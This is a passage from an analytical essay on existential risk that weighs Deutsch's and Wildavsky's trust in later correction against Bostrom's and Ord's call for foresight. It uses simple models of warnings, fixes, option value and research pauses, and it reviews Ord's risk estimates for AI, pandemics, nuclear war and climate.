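Deutsch can reply that we can see that a method is biased without knowing the right answer. For example, a shopkeeper who predicts her bank balance by subtracting her unpaid bills and ignoring future sales can know that her figure is too low, even though she doesn't know how much she will sell.

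But a forecast that leaves out future discoveries omits new dangers as well as new solutions. A forecaster in 1900, for example, would have missed nuclear weapons. If the unforeseen dangers outweigh the solutions, even a pessimistic forecast will have been too optimistic. Deutsch needs a further assumption to conclude that such forecasts are too pessimistic. He writes that an optimist expects the creation of knowledge to amount to progress even when its unforeseeable consequences are included. That may be right, but it is an expectation about the balance of good and bad discoveries, and someone who forecasts risk is entitled to ask for evidence.

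The charge of pessimism is weak against an all-things-considered estimate that already includes some chance of a solution nobody has imagined. The forecaster may have misjudged that chance, but she could have overestimated it as easily as underestimated it.

### The case against precaution

Deutsch describes two opposite mistakes. Blind optimism means going ahead as if one knew that nothing bad will happen. Blind pessimism, which he equates with the precautionary principle, means avoiding everything not known to be safe.

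David Deutsch's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* applies the precautionary principle of avoiding everything not known to be safe to the principle itself. The civilisations that failed in the past were poor, had feeble technology and misunderstood much of the world. Caution about innovation would not have saved them, because they needed better knowledge. People who recommend such caution today must think that our civilisation is an exception and we already know enough to be safe if we stay as we are. But nobody knows that staying as we are is safe, so someone who followed the principle strictly would have to avoid that too.

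This matters most for dangers that nobody has thought of, because nobody can prepare a specific defence against them. People can only build up abilities that would be useful against many dangers. Deutsch defines wealth as the range of physical changes one can cause, so a wealthier society, in his sense, can respond in more ways. He also thinks the most important knowledge in an optimistic society's institutions is how to detect and remove errors. He told Walker that people once had arguments against democracy that sounded unanswerable, such as that 51% of voters would tax the other 49% into starvation. Nothing like that happened, and he credits "traditions of criticism", meaning settled habits of letting people challenge what others believe and do.

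On this view, slowing the growth of knowledge is dangerous because the next problem arrives whether or not people are ready for it. Deutsch made a related point to the podcast host Sam Harris in *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016). He said a civilisation could become so comfortable that everybody did the same things for ever and nobody suffered much, but a nearby supernova or something similar would eventually wipe it out unless it did something about the danger.

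That is a good argument against permanent stagnation but a weak one against a short delay, because Deutsch was talking about tens or hundreds of millions of years. Spending ten years testing a dangerous technology would hardly change anyone's chance of dying in a supernova. A delay does more harm when the danger is closer. If people postponed a new method of making vaccines by ten years, for instance, a pandemic could easily arrive in the meantime.

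The argument also works best against the extreme version of precaution that Deutsch describes. Many people who favour precaution want something milder, such as evidence of safety before a company releases a product that could do enormous harm. When Walker asked whether it could ever be right to halt research on a technology, Deutsch could not at first think of a case. He then allowed that there might be an argument, under some circumstances, for a moratorium on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly. But he worried that bad actors would ignore a moratorium if breaking it gave them a military advantage.

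Deutsch's views on climate change show what he would do instead. He told Horgan that the most important response is geoengineering, deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting some sunlight back into space. He ranked limiting the climate's effects on people second and cutting carbon dioxide emissions third. Most governments have put cutting emissions first. Deutsch's order makes sense if one expects people to find good remedies, but it is riskier if the remedies arrive late or have side effects.

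### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky reached a similar conclusion in *Searching for Safety* (1988) by studying how societies manage everyday hazards. He compared two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, as when a government bans a drug. Resilience is the ability to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear and to learn from them. His example of resilience is a biomedical industry that can develop new drugs for new diseases.

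In *Aaron Wildavsky*, an interview with Michael Phillips, Wildavsky said that the same things both help and harm people. Chlorine in drinking water forms chloroform, a weak cause of cancer, but people who drink untreated water are likely to catch something worse. Since nobody can sort the world into safe and dangerous things and ban the dangerous ones, people have to find better combinations by trying them. He used the phrase "trial without error" for the opposite policy, which forbids anyone to try something new without first guaranteeing that it will do no harm.

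A policy of prevention also needs good predictions of what will go wrong and how likely it is. Wildavsky asked a variety of people and searched the literature for anyone who had predicted an important development in his lifetime, such as the computer revolution or nuclear warfare, and he thought nobody had. He concluded that many of the evils people guard against will never happen or will turn out mild, and that the money spent guarding against them is wasted. He thought this waste mattered because richer people and countries are generally healthier and safer.

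Wildavsky also complained about how regulators calculate risks. Engineers used to estimate the greatest load a bridge would carry and then multiply by ten or more to be safe. Regulators had begun to add a safety margin at every step of a calculation that might have two hundred steps. If the margins multiply, even 10% at each step inflates the result by a factor of about 190 million, and nobody can tell how large the original risk was. He thought people should estimate the risk first and decide separately how careful to be. This is good advice for estimates of catastrophe too, since an estimator who quietly rounds up each step to be safe gets a number that means very little.

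Wildavsky's main example in the interview is AIDS. He knew of nobody who had foreseen such a disease, so nobody could have prepared a remedy. But by the time it appeared, people had already built a lively biotechnology industry for other purposes. He concluded that health and safety depend on "generalizable resources", such as wealth, knowledge and communications, which people can apply to needs they don't yet know about.

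Later events support him, though with a terrible loss of life. Doctors first reported AIDS in 1981, and by 1996 they had combinations of drugs that could keep patients alive. Fifteen years is quick by the standards of medical history. Even so, more than 40 million people have died of AIDS-related illnesses, many of them after 1996 because they could not get the drugs. HIV also usually takes years to kill the people it infects, which gave researchers time that a faster virus would not have.

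According to the publisher's summary of his book, Wildavsky thought that resilience is usually better than prevention but that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He told Phillips that people should prevent a danger when they know what will happen, how and when it will happen, and what to do about it without making things worse. These conditions are hard to meet for dangers that have never happened before, so if we required all of them, we would leave these dangers to later correction and prevent only familiar ones.

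Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety* for the *Cato Journal*, liked the book but thought that good risk management needs both anticipation and a general ability to respond. He pointed out that insurers already distinguish between preventing a loss and protecting people from its effects. He agreed that anticipation is difficult or even impossible with unfamiliar technologies, and that a general ability to respond may then be better value. But he noted that pessimists could reasonably say it was too early to judge nuclear weapons and genetically engineered microbes. He also doubted that extra wealth always brings extra safety, since people in Utah lived much longer than people in Nevada even though Utah was poorer.

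Wildavsky illustrates resilience with chapters on how the human body overcomes infections and how ecosystems recover from disruption. These examples offer limited reassurance. An ecosystem often recovers after a fire because seeds and animals arrive from places that didn't burn. A body recovers from many infections, but some kill it, and the species survives only because other people do.

Wildavsky's scepticism about prediction is also in some tension with his confidence about particular technologies. He argued for releasing genetically engineered organisms into the environment because even their critics agreed that the chance of serious harm was remote, while the benefits over the next couple of decades would be very large. This argument depends on a forecast about a new technology, including a rough probability of harm. The forecast may well have been good, but someone who judged the harm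 to be less remote, or much worse, would have reached the opposite conclusion by the same reasoning.

### Whether the solution comes in time

Neither Deutsch nor Wildavsky claims that people will always cope. Deutsch describes optimism as "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". At the start of his conversation with Harris, he conceded that because the future is unpredictable, there is no guarantee that our civilisation or our species will survive. He thought the only guarantee was that we can survive.

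The difference matters because Deutsch's principle includes time and resources. Suppose astronomers discovered a large asteroid one week before it was due to hit Earth. People could learn to deflect it given more time, but the laws of physics might well prevent them from doing so in one week with the rockets available. Everyone could then die even though Deutsch's principle was true. He accepts that some evils are insuperable in the short run. If a problem is soluble, we can therefore infer that the chance of eventually solving it is above zero if people survive long enough, but not how likely they are to solve it by the deadline.

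His own account of history gives an optimist reason to worry that solutions won't arrive in time. He guesses that several societies, such as ancient Athens and Renaissance Florence, began to develop a tradition of criticism like ours, and that every such tradition soon ended except, so far, our own. He told Walker that the way universities fund and reward scientists now suppresses fundamental discoveries. If he is right, the knowledge people need in an emergency may come more slowly than it could have.

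He also thinks we are in serious danger from people who want to destroy civilisation. When Horgan asked what worried him most, he said that people with evil ideologies might have weapons of mass destruction, and that nobody had a plan for defending everyone else. He told Walker that hostile states have little to gain from attacking the democracies with biological weapons, because the democracies have nuclear ones. This gives the democracies decades to deal with such states. Meanwhile, building nuclear weapons takes a smaller and smaller share of a country's wealth. He said we would eventually have to learn how to spread the values of the Enlightenment to bad actors, because "otherwise we're doomed".

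In the same conversation, he praised how well societies raise children, and guessed that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. That is about 80 of the eight billion people now alive. Police and courts can cope with 80 dangerous people who have guns. But if weapons keep getting cheaper until one person can make something that kills millions, the same record would no longer be enough.

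The astrophysicist Martin Rees shares much of Deutsch's confidence in science but is gloomier about how people will use it. In a debate before an audience, *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (Deutsch and Rees, 2015), Deutsch argued that all problems come from a lack of knowledge. Rees called himself an optimist about technology and a pessimist about politics, and warned of possible catastrophes. He has written elsewhere that he sees no scientific obstacle to a sustainable world after 2050, in which poor countries have narrowed the gap with rich ones, but that he is pessimistic because what actually happens falls short of what is possible.

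Deutsch would count political failures as failures of knowledge. He told Horgan that war, like every other evil, exists because people don't yet know enough, and that world peace is possible. This seems to redescribe Rees's worry without removing it. If getting rival governments to cooperate takes a kind of knowledge, people have sought it for thousands of years and only partly found it. It also isn't enough for one person to have this knowledge. Unlike an engineer who works out how to build a safer reactor and can then build one, a diplomat who works out how two countries could both disarm still has to persuade them. Deutsch concedes nearly as much when he says that nobody has yet solved the problem of spreading the Enlightenment to bad actors.

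The remaining disagreement between Deutsch and Rees is mostly about what they expect to happen. Deutsch expects progress to continue, and he told Harris that he found it fairly implausible that we would destroy ourselves. Rees is more worried. Neither can derive his expectation from the principle that problems are soluble, so they would have to settle the matter by looking at how well people have done so far and how much time people are likely to have to deal with particular dangers.

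### Preserving the means of correction

Followers of Popper and Deutsch also have a reason to be especially careful about existential risk. The quotation site Quotewise records Deutsch asking whether the duty not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes might be the only moral duty, from which all the others follow. Hall (2024) presents this duty as a new basis for morality in *Objective Morality II*, a podcast episode about Deutsch's philosophy. Deutsch explained the duty to Harris by arguing that an institution that stops people from improving their moral ideas could be right only if somebody had already found the final truth. Since nobody has, protecting the means of improving knowledge matters more than protecting any particular piece of it.

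Deutsch's example in that conversation was slavery, so applying the duty to existential risk is an inference from what he said, though a short one. Any of our beliefs may be mistaken, including the belief that some new weapon or technology is safe. It is usually reasonable to act on such beliefs because, if we are wrong, somebody will notice and correct the mistake. After extinction nobody would be left to notice, and under a permanent worldwide tyranny people might notice but be unable to do anything. By this standard, an existential catastrophe is the worst error people could make, because it takes away their ability to correct that error and every other one. Anyone who takes human fallibility seriously should go to considerable trouble to avoid it.

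Deutsch's exception to the principle that every disease has a possible cure supports the inference. He excludes brain damage that has scattered the knowledge that made up the patient's personality. Once that knowledge is gone, a doctor could perhaps produce a healthy person, but not the same one. The same would be true of everybody if humanity died out and its knowledge were lost.

The duty favours precautions that people can criticise and undo. A five-year pause on one line of research, with a public review at the end, fits this much better than a permanent ban, because if the pause is a mistake, people can find out and lift it. A government could also try to prevent dangerous inventions by watching all scientists, censoring their results and punishing anyone who objected, but this would destroy the means of correction it was meant to protect. If the government was wrong about what was dangerous,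 nobody would be free to say so.

The duty cannot be absolute either. If people had to avoid every possible threat to the means of correction, no matter what they gave up, even a one in a billion chance of extinction would override everything else. This is the trap Deutsch described when Walker asked him about AI doom. Deutsch doesn't seem to treat survival as absolute, since he told Harris he could imagine situations in which it would be right for the human race to commit suicide. A Popperian who accepts the duty still has to decide which dangers are serious enough to justify slowing down, and what people would lose by doing so. That requires some judgement of how likely each danger is, even if she would rather express it as an explanation than as a number.

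## Why some risks cannot be left to correction

The Apollo engineers learned from the fire of 1967, but Bostrom argues that nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe. People learned to manage dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, because these happened many times and humanity survived them. He calls this approach "unworkable" for existential risks. In his view, people have to foresee such a danger and pay to prevent it before anything has gone wrong.

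He expects them to find this hard. Our institutions, moral norms and fears developed through experience of smaller disasters, and we may not take extinction as seriously as we should because we have never seen it happen. Preventing it also benefits every country, including those that contribute nothing, so each country is tempted to leave the expense to others.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, also wants "foresight rather than trial and error", because existential risks allow no second chances. He thinks human action can reduce the greatest risks because they come from human action. Deutsch could accept most of that, but the two disagree about timing, since Ord thinks people must solve these problems before the first failure.

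Bostrom's claim is partly true by definition. If people recover from a disaster, it wasn't an existential catastrophe, so nobody can correct an existential catastrophe afterwards. But people may still be able to learn from smaller events that happen first, and how often they can is an empirical question.

Ord's book opens with a case of this kind. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American warship dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The crew had no radio contact and couldn't tell whether war had begun. The captain ordered them to prepare a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the political officer agreed. The captains of the other three submarines in the group needed only their political officer's agreement to fire. But B-59 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.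 Ord thinks a nuclear strike would most likely have led to full-scale nuclear war.

People did learn from the Cuban missile crisis. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, note that Kennedy and Khrushchev set up a direct link between their governments because slow messages had made the crisis so dangerous. But the near miss aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 became public only decades later, so for most of the Cold War hardly anyone could learn from it.

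### Four obstacles

Correction may fail because nobody survives to carry it out. A large enough asteroid or a deadly enough engineered virus could kill everyone.

People may also survive and be unable to undo the harm, as in the unrecoverable collapse and dystopia that Ord's definition includes.

Sometimes people could fix a problem, but not quickly enough. Bostrom describes a "doomsday virus" that combines high mortality with a long delay before symptoms appear. By the time doctors noticed it, most of the people it was going to kill might already be carrying it.

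Finally, there may be no smaller failure to learn from. Bostrom discusses an old speculation that a particle accelerator could make empty space collapse into a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. This seems impossible according to the best current theories, but if it were possible, we would have no warning and no chance to correct the mistake. Bostrom says that most serious existential risks have no milder precedents. Asteroids are an exception, because small ones hit Earth fairly often.

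People cannot undo extinction or permanent tyranny. Whether they can correct course beforehand depends on how fast the danger develops and whether there is any warning.

Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, worries that researchers encourage people to picture a catastrophe as a single event that either happens or doesn't. Most catastrophes would be the end of a long process, and people could intervene at many points. A nuclear war, for example, would need years of weapons-building and then a crisis that both sides mishandled. This helps the critics, because a process with many stages has more places where something small can go wrong first. But people also have to be able to see the stages, and Burton accepts that for some dangers the process hardly matters to us.

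### Warnings and fixes

A simple model brings out what the two camps disagree about. Let *h* be the probability of catastrophe if nobody corrects anything along the way. Let *w* be the chance that a survivable warning comes first, meaning a smaller failure that reveals the danger while there is still time to act. Let *c* be the chance that the warning leads people to an adequate fix in time. The remaining risk is then:

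h × (1 − w × c)

If *h* is 10%, *w* is 60% and *c* is 70%, there is a 42% chance that people get both a warning and a fix, and the remaining risk is 10% × 0.58, or 5.8%. All these numbers are invented for illustration. Keeping *h* at 10% and changing the other two gives:

| Chance of a warning (w) | 30% chance of a fix (c) | 70% chance of a fix (c) | 90% chance of a fix (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.7% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
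| 60% | 8.2% | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| 90% | 7.3% | 3.7% | 1.9% |

Two people who agree about the underlying danger can therefore differ by a factor of five in their risk estimates. The critics usually expect people to notice problems and solve them, so they expect both a high chance of a warning (*w*) and a high chance of a fix (*c*). Bostrom argues that *w* is low for most existential risks. If he is right, human ingenuity makes little difference. When *w* is 10%, even a certain fix (*c* = 100%) would only reduce the risk from 10% to 9%. People who think humanity will get only one attempt at controlling a very capable AI are making the same kind of claim.

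Deutsch would probably refuse to put a number on *c*, since it depends on future discoveries. But anyone who proposes to leave a danger to later correction is still relying on both a warning and a timely fix, whether or not they can say how likely those are.

The model leaves out a lot. Strictly, *w* and *c* should describe only cases that would otherwise have ended in catastrophe. A hundred minor laboratory accidents may be poor evidence about an attack by someone who is careful to give no warning.

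People often fail to act on a second warning for the same reason that they failed to act on the first, so several warnings may give less protection than their number suggests. If three warnings each had a 70% chance of producing a fix, the chance that at least one would do so is 97% if they are independent, but lower if they tend to fail together. In 2007, for example, the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in livestock escaped from a British research facility through a badly maintained pipe. Wiblin and colleagues report that the authorities renewed the laboratory's licence after repairs, and that the virus leaked again two weeks later.

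People also have to want to apply a known fix and keep applying it. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), Ord said that trial and error only really works while people still feel the sting of the last error, which may last a couple of election cycles or sometimes a few generations. So *c* can fall as people forget a warning.

In the model, foresight lowers *h* through precautions taken before any warning. In the original example, halving *h* to 5% would halve the remaining risk to 2.9%, while raising the chance of a fix from 70% to 90% would leave it at 4.6%. Real choices depend on what each improvement costs, but there is no reason to choose only one. The more doubtful the warning, the more a cautious person will want to spend on prevention.

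### The value of waiting

Some dangers arrive whatever people do, but others come from actions that people could postpone. When such an action can't be undone, waiting can be valuable because people may learn more before they commit themselves. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for development that permanently destroys a natural area.

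Suppose an irreversible act has an 80% chance of gaining 10 units and a 20% chance of losing 30. The expected gain from acting now is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so acting looks better than doing nothing.

Now suppose a study costing 1 would reveal in advance whether the act is harmful. People would then go ahead only if it is safe, and gain 10. The expected result is 0.8 × 10 − 1, or 7, so waiting for the study is better than acting immediately by 5. The study would be worth doing at any cost below 6, the expected loss it avoids.

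Even if the study detected only half of the harmful cases, and never raised a false alarm, the expected result would be 8 − 3 − 1, or 4, which is still twice as good as acting now. But trial and error is often the best policy when errors can be reversed with little loss. If people could act, discover the harm and undo the act at a total loss of 2, the expected result of acting now would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2, or 7.6, slightly better than doing even a perfect study first.

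Quasi-option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open while more information arrives. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) show in *Quasi-Option Value* that someone who ignores the chance of learning more will always understate the case for holding back. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's caution that people should sometimes take irreversible actions anyway. In the example, if the study cost 7, learning first would yield only 1, so acting now would be better.

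The same reasoning applies to precautions, because they can be irreversible too. The OECD's example is money spent on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. Bostrom imagines a much more serious case, in which a laboratory has invented a machine that can build almost anything atom by atom, and anyone who copies it could soon release tiny self-replicating robots that destroy all life. He thinks that if a country refused controls on the technology and persuasion failed, other countries should be ready to use force. They could not wait for a demonstration of the danger, because it "might itself be the end".

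He may be right under his assumptions. But a war is also irreversible for the people it kills, and the forecast that justified it could be wrong. The chance of learning more is therefore a reason to try inspections or a temporary halt before anyone attacks. Deutsch's concern for keeping mistakes correctable matters most here, because a government might do something terrible in response to a danger that doesn't exist.

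### When people can learn only by acting

Critical rationalists can object that the example assumes somebody can find out in advance whether something is dangerous, when people often discover this only by trying it. Wildavsky thought people generally become safer through such trial and error.

Fisher and Hanemann agree that the source of the information matters. They call learning dependent when the information comes only from the development itself, and independent when people can get it in some other way. Dependent learning strengthens the case for at least some development. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. But biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without clearing the land where they grow. Fisher and Hanemann thought that independent learning often described environmental decisions better,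 though they said this depended on the facts of each case.

Suppose that in the earlier example no study is possible, but people can try the act at a tenth of full scale. If the act is safe, they gain 1 from the trial and another 9 when they complete the act. If it is harmful, they lose 3 and stop. The expected result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3, or 7.4, which is even better than the result with the study.

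This works because a trial at a tenth of the scale does a tenth of the harm. If the harm is all or nothing, the small trial loses the full 30, and the expected result falls back to 2. A drug trial with twenty volunteers limits the damage to those twenty people, but a contagious virus released in one village can spread beyond it. Whether people can safely learn by acting therefore depends mainly on whether a small trial can do only a small amount of harm.

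In recent economic models, the best pace for adopting a new technology depends on how people learn about its harms and whether they can reverse its adoption. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that faster adoption is generally better if regulators learn about AI's harms only from its use, because the harms come to light sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if it can be reversed. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption, typically with a slow start, is best when society can learn about the risks over time. In the model of *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), people learn both by using a technology and by waiting. Using it is risky because they cannot undo it, but waiting also has a downside because they are impatient. Holding back at first lets them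 stop later if they learn that the technology is too dangerous.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) describes a machine learning algorithm for settings where one bad action can do irreparable damage. The algorithm starts with a policy that works well in familiar conditions, and it can always abstain from acting. It experiments only where it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic, which in practice means conditions that aren't too unfamiliar. A careful experimenter might follow the same rule, and Wildavsky's followers could accept much of it. But following it requires knowing where mistakes stop being survivable, and that may be unknown for a new kind of weapon or organism.

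Even when people can learn safely, it isn't always best to do all the learning at the start. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyses when to pause AI development for a fixed length of time. An early pause protects more of the development that follows, but knowledge gained from weak systems may not apply to stronger ones. In the model, the fraction still useful after a capability gain of ΔF is e^(−dΔF), where *d* measures how quickly the knowledge loses its value as capability rises. If *d* is 0.5 and capability rises by 2 units, about 37% is still useful. A later pause may also be more productive, because stronger models can help with safety research, but it offers no protection against the risks that come before it. If safety research is equally productive at every stage and its results never lose their value, an early pause is best.

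People can also find some errors before acting. Popper liked to say that we can let our theories die in our place. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists could not safely try igniting a small part of the atmosphere, so they did calculations and checked them for mistakes. This is both foresight in Bostrom's sense and criticism in Popper's, so the two camps need not disagree on this point. Checking calculations is less reliable than running a test, and Wiblin and colleagues report that many of the bomb scientists feared their calculations had missed something.

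A more radical reply is that caution is also risky. Forrester (2019), in *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper*, applies Deutsch's ideas to the essayist Nassim Taleb's worry about "ruin", a loss from which there is no recovery. Taleb wants anyone who proposes an action that might ruin the whole world to prove that it is safe. Forrester gives Deutsch's answer that staying as we are may be unsafe too, because our existing knowledge may contain undetected fatal errors. He adds that we can't know a limit to how bad a mistake might be, because if we did, we would know we were right whenever more than that was at stake.

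Forrester is right that doing nothing is also risky, but that doesn't mean the two risks are similar in size. Ord pointed out to Wiblin and colleagues that our species has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had carried a 1% chance of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 1 in 500 million. The natural risk is therefore probably much lower than 1% per century, but we have no comparable record for engineered viruses.

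Bostrom cautions that this record may make the past look safer than it was, because members of an intelligent species can only look back if their species survived, however rarely that happens. The record also covers very little of modern society, where Forrester's hidden errors may lie. It is still some evidence about old dangers, but we have no evidence of this kind about new ones.

### Where correction is a sound plan

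The obstacles don't affect all dangers equally. This table gives a rough judgement of five of them:

| Danger | Could everyone die? | Could survivors suffer permanent harm? | Could it outrun the response? | Would smaller failures warn people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Yes, from the largest | Yes, through collapse | If astronomers find it late | Yes |
| Nuclear war | Doubtful | Yes, through collapse | Yes, once it starts | Yes, through near misses |
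| Engineered pandemics | Possibly | Yes, through collapse | Yes | Accidents might; an attack might not |
| Climate change | Very unlikely | Partly | Mostly no | Yes |
| Lasting tyranny | No | Yes | Possibly | Partly |

Correction is a good plan for small asteroids. The object that flattened trees within 40 km in 1908 was about 60 metres across, roughly the size of the asteroid 2024 YR4. If a mission to deflect one that size failed, the result could be terrible for one region, but engineers elsewhere would learn from the failure. According to Bostrom, an asteroid would probably have to be at least 1 km across, and more likely 3 to 10 km, to threaten everyone. In 2002 he thought a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb would have a good chance of diverting one if astronomers saw it in time. But Wiblin and colleagues reported in 2020 that no deflection method yet proposed would work on an asteroid large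 enough to cause extinction. Relying on correction for the largest asteroids would therefore mean relying on a method that hasn't been invented, though such impacts are so rare that people probably have a long time to invent one.

For nuclear war, correction works between crises but hardly at all during a war. Governments can respond to a near miss by improving communications or removing weapons from alert, but each near miss could itself have started a war. Once large numbers of missiles are in the air, people have less than an hour to respond. Foresight doesn't guarantee safety either. Bostrom notes that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway.

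Engineered pandemics are harder to leave to correction. In 2020, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. His main reason for the difference was that evolution favours germs that spread, and favours killing the host only when that helps them spread. A weapon designer may be trying to kill as many people as possible. An attacker can also learn from failed attempts, so trial and error may improve the weapon as well as the defence.

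Bostrom describes how Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive for mice accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. The virus doesn't affect people, so the accident was a survivable warning of what might be possible with smallpox. But the researchers soon published their work, and a published method can't be made secret again. Correction is a sound plan for ordinary laboratory accidents and for improving vaccines after natural outbreaks, but a poor one for preventing the spread of instructions for making a weapon.

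Climate change comes closest to what the critics have in mind. The harm grows visibly over decades, and people can change policy repeatedly as they learn. Ord looked into whether the oceans could boil away, as they may have on Venus, and found research concluding that carbon dioxide alone could not cause this. A less extreme process that might add 40°C also seems unlikely, though scientists are less sure. Bostrom himself hoped in 2002 that people would have the technology to stop runaway warming before it became truly dangerous, which is the trust in later invention that Deutsch recommends. But carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, and nobody can bring back an extinct species, so waiting still does lasting harm.

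Lasting tyranny is different because its rulers might deliberately remove the means of correction. Bostrom imagines a world government that uses advanced surveillance or mind control to make rebellion impossible. Past tyrannies give some idea of how this could begin, and it is encouraging that so many fell, but they always had an outside world. Wiblin and colleagues note that the Soviet Union covered 16% of the world's land and that the Mongol Empire at its height ruled about a quarter of the world's people. Nobody knows how long a tyranny would last if it had no foreign enemies and its opponents had nowhere to flee. Correction works well while there are free elections and a free press, but it may be too late to correct a tyranny once they are gone.

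### Recovery from collapse

A disaster could also destroy civilisation without killing everyone. The existential risk then depends on how likely the survivors are to rebuild. If a nuclear war had a 10% chance of causing a collapse, and survivors had an 80% chance of eventually recovering, the existential risk from that collapse would be 2%.

Bostrom thinks recovery is not completely certain. Earlier societies industrialised using coal, oil and minerals that were easy to reach, and people have since used up many of these. Survivors with plenty of records of modern technology would have an advantage the first inventors lacked. Deutsch's principle would favour a hopeful view, since someone who already understands how to generate electricity from a river has less need of coal. But a few surviving books would help only if there were still a society that could use them. Bostrom says "let's not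 try that experiment", and it is hard to disagree.

Rebuilding after a collapse counts as correction only if people also remove the cause. A town that rebuilds its flooded houses on the same low ground has recovered but has not corrected the problem. Similarly, survivors of a nuclear war might restore their cities and then build the same weapons. If civilisation collapsed five times, with an 80% chance of recovery each time, it would have only about a 33% chance of recovering every time.

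## How an estimate can include human response

The best-known estimate of existential risk, Ord's 1 in 6, accounts for human response, although critics often say that people who make such estimates assume everyone will go on doing what they do now. In *The Precipice*, Ord writes that his figures allow for the possibility that we "get our act together and start taking these risks very seriously". He says that figures based on business as usual would have been substantially higher, and misleading, because people will probably respond as the dangers grow.

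He compares the situation to Russian roulette. He suggests that we were perhaps heading for a game with two bullets in the gun, but he thinks we will remove one before it is time to pull the trigger, and there might just be time to remove the other too. With six chambers, two bullets mean a 1 in 3 chance of death and one means 1 in 6, so he expects human response to roughly halve the risk. The 1 in 3 deserves less weight than the 1 in 6 because it comes from a loose image.

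Several different beliefs about human response could lead someone to lower her risk estimate from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6. She might be certain that people will respond and expect them to halve the risk. She might instead see a 50% chance of a response that removes the danger completely. Evidence that governments were ignoring the problem would hardly change her estimate in the first case, if she still expected scientists to deal with it, but would change it a great deal in the second. Anyone who wants to criticise Ord's allowance for response therefore needs to know more than the two totals.

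### The parts of the total

Ord also gives separate estimates for particular dangers, which *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reproduces. The main ones are:

| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity, such as dystopia or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
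| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

If these dangers were independent, the chance of at least one causing a catastrophe would be about 18%, close to Ord's 1 in 6. Without AI, it would be about 9%, so his total depends heavily on how well he expects people to deal with AI.

MichaelA could not tell exactly what Ord meant by "unaligned AI". The term might cover only systems that pursue goals their operators never intended, or also systems that obey a malicious operator. This matters for human response because research that makes AI more obedient would help with the first problem but might worsen the second.

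Deutsch would probably dislike Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers more than his other figures, because it puts a number on things nobody has thought of. But by including it, Ord counts more than the problems he can see. Someone who allows for unforeseen dangers should also allow for unforeseen remedies, and readers can't tell from Ord's totals how much he allowed for those.

Ord says each estimate could easily be three times higher or lower, which gives a range of 1 in 90 to 1 in 10 for engineered pandemics. His allowance for human response changes the total risk by only a factor of two, so someone could completely reject his view of human response and still arrive at a figure within his margin of error.

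### Lowering a risk and learning that it was lower

In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed how the risks he considered largest had changed. He thought the risk from climate change now looked lower, partly because people had acted and partly because scientists had learned more.

Climate researchers used four standard paths for the greenhouse effect up to 2100, and many of the direst predictions assumed the highest one. Ord reports that we are now clearly not on that path and are heading somewhere between the lowest two. He partly credits people's response to the threat.

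The other change concerns climate sensitivity, roughly the warming that would follow if carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level. The doubling alone would cause about 1.2°C of warming, but water vapour and clouds add an amount that is hard to calculate. For 40 years, scientists gave a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C, which left about a 1 in 6 chance of a higher value. In its latest assessment, the United Nations climate panel narrowed the likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C and put the chance that sensitivity is below 5°C at 95%.

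When both things happen at once, it is easy to give people too much credit. Suppose researchers estimated the risk of a climate catastrophe for each combination of emissions and sensitivity (these numbers are invented):

| | Old evidence on sensitivity | New evidence on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Old emissions path | 10 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| New emissions path | 4 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |

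The published estimate would fall from 10 to 2. Judged by the new evidence, though, the risk was only 5 to begin with, so human ingenuity would explain only the fall from 5 to 2, and better data would explain the rest.

Even the change in emissions is only partly a response to danger. Some power companies would have switched from coal to gas because it was cheaper, and the highest emissions path may never have been very likely.

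Ord also found that people had made some risks worse. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons was due to expire in early 2026, and he thought stockpiles would probably grow after falling since 1986. One foundation had stopped funding work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, after providing about 45% of the field's funding. A forecaster who had assumed in 2020 that existing efforts would continue would have been too optimistic.

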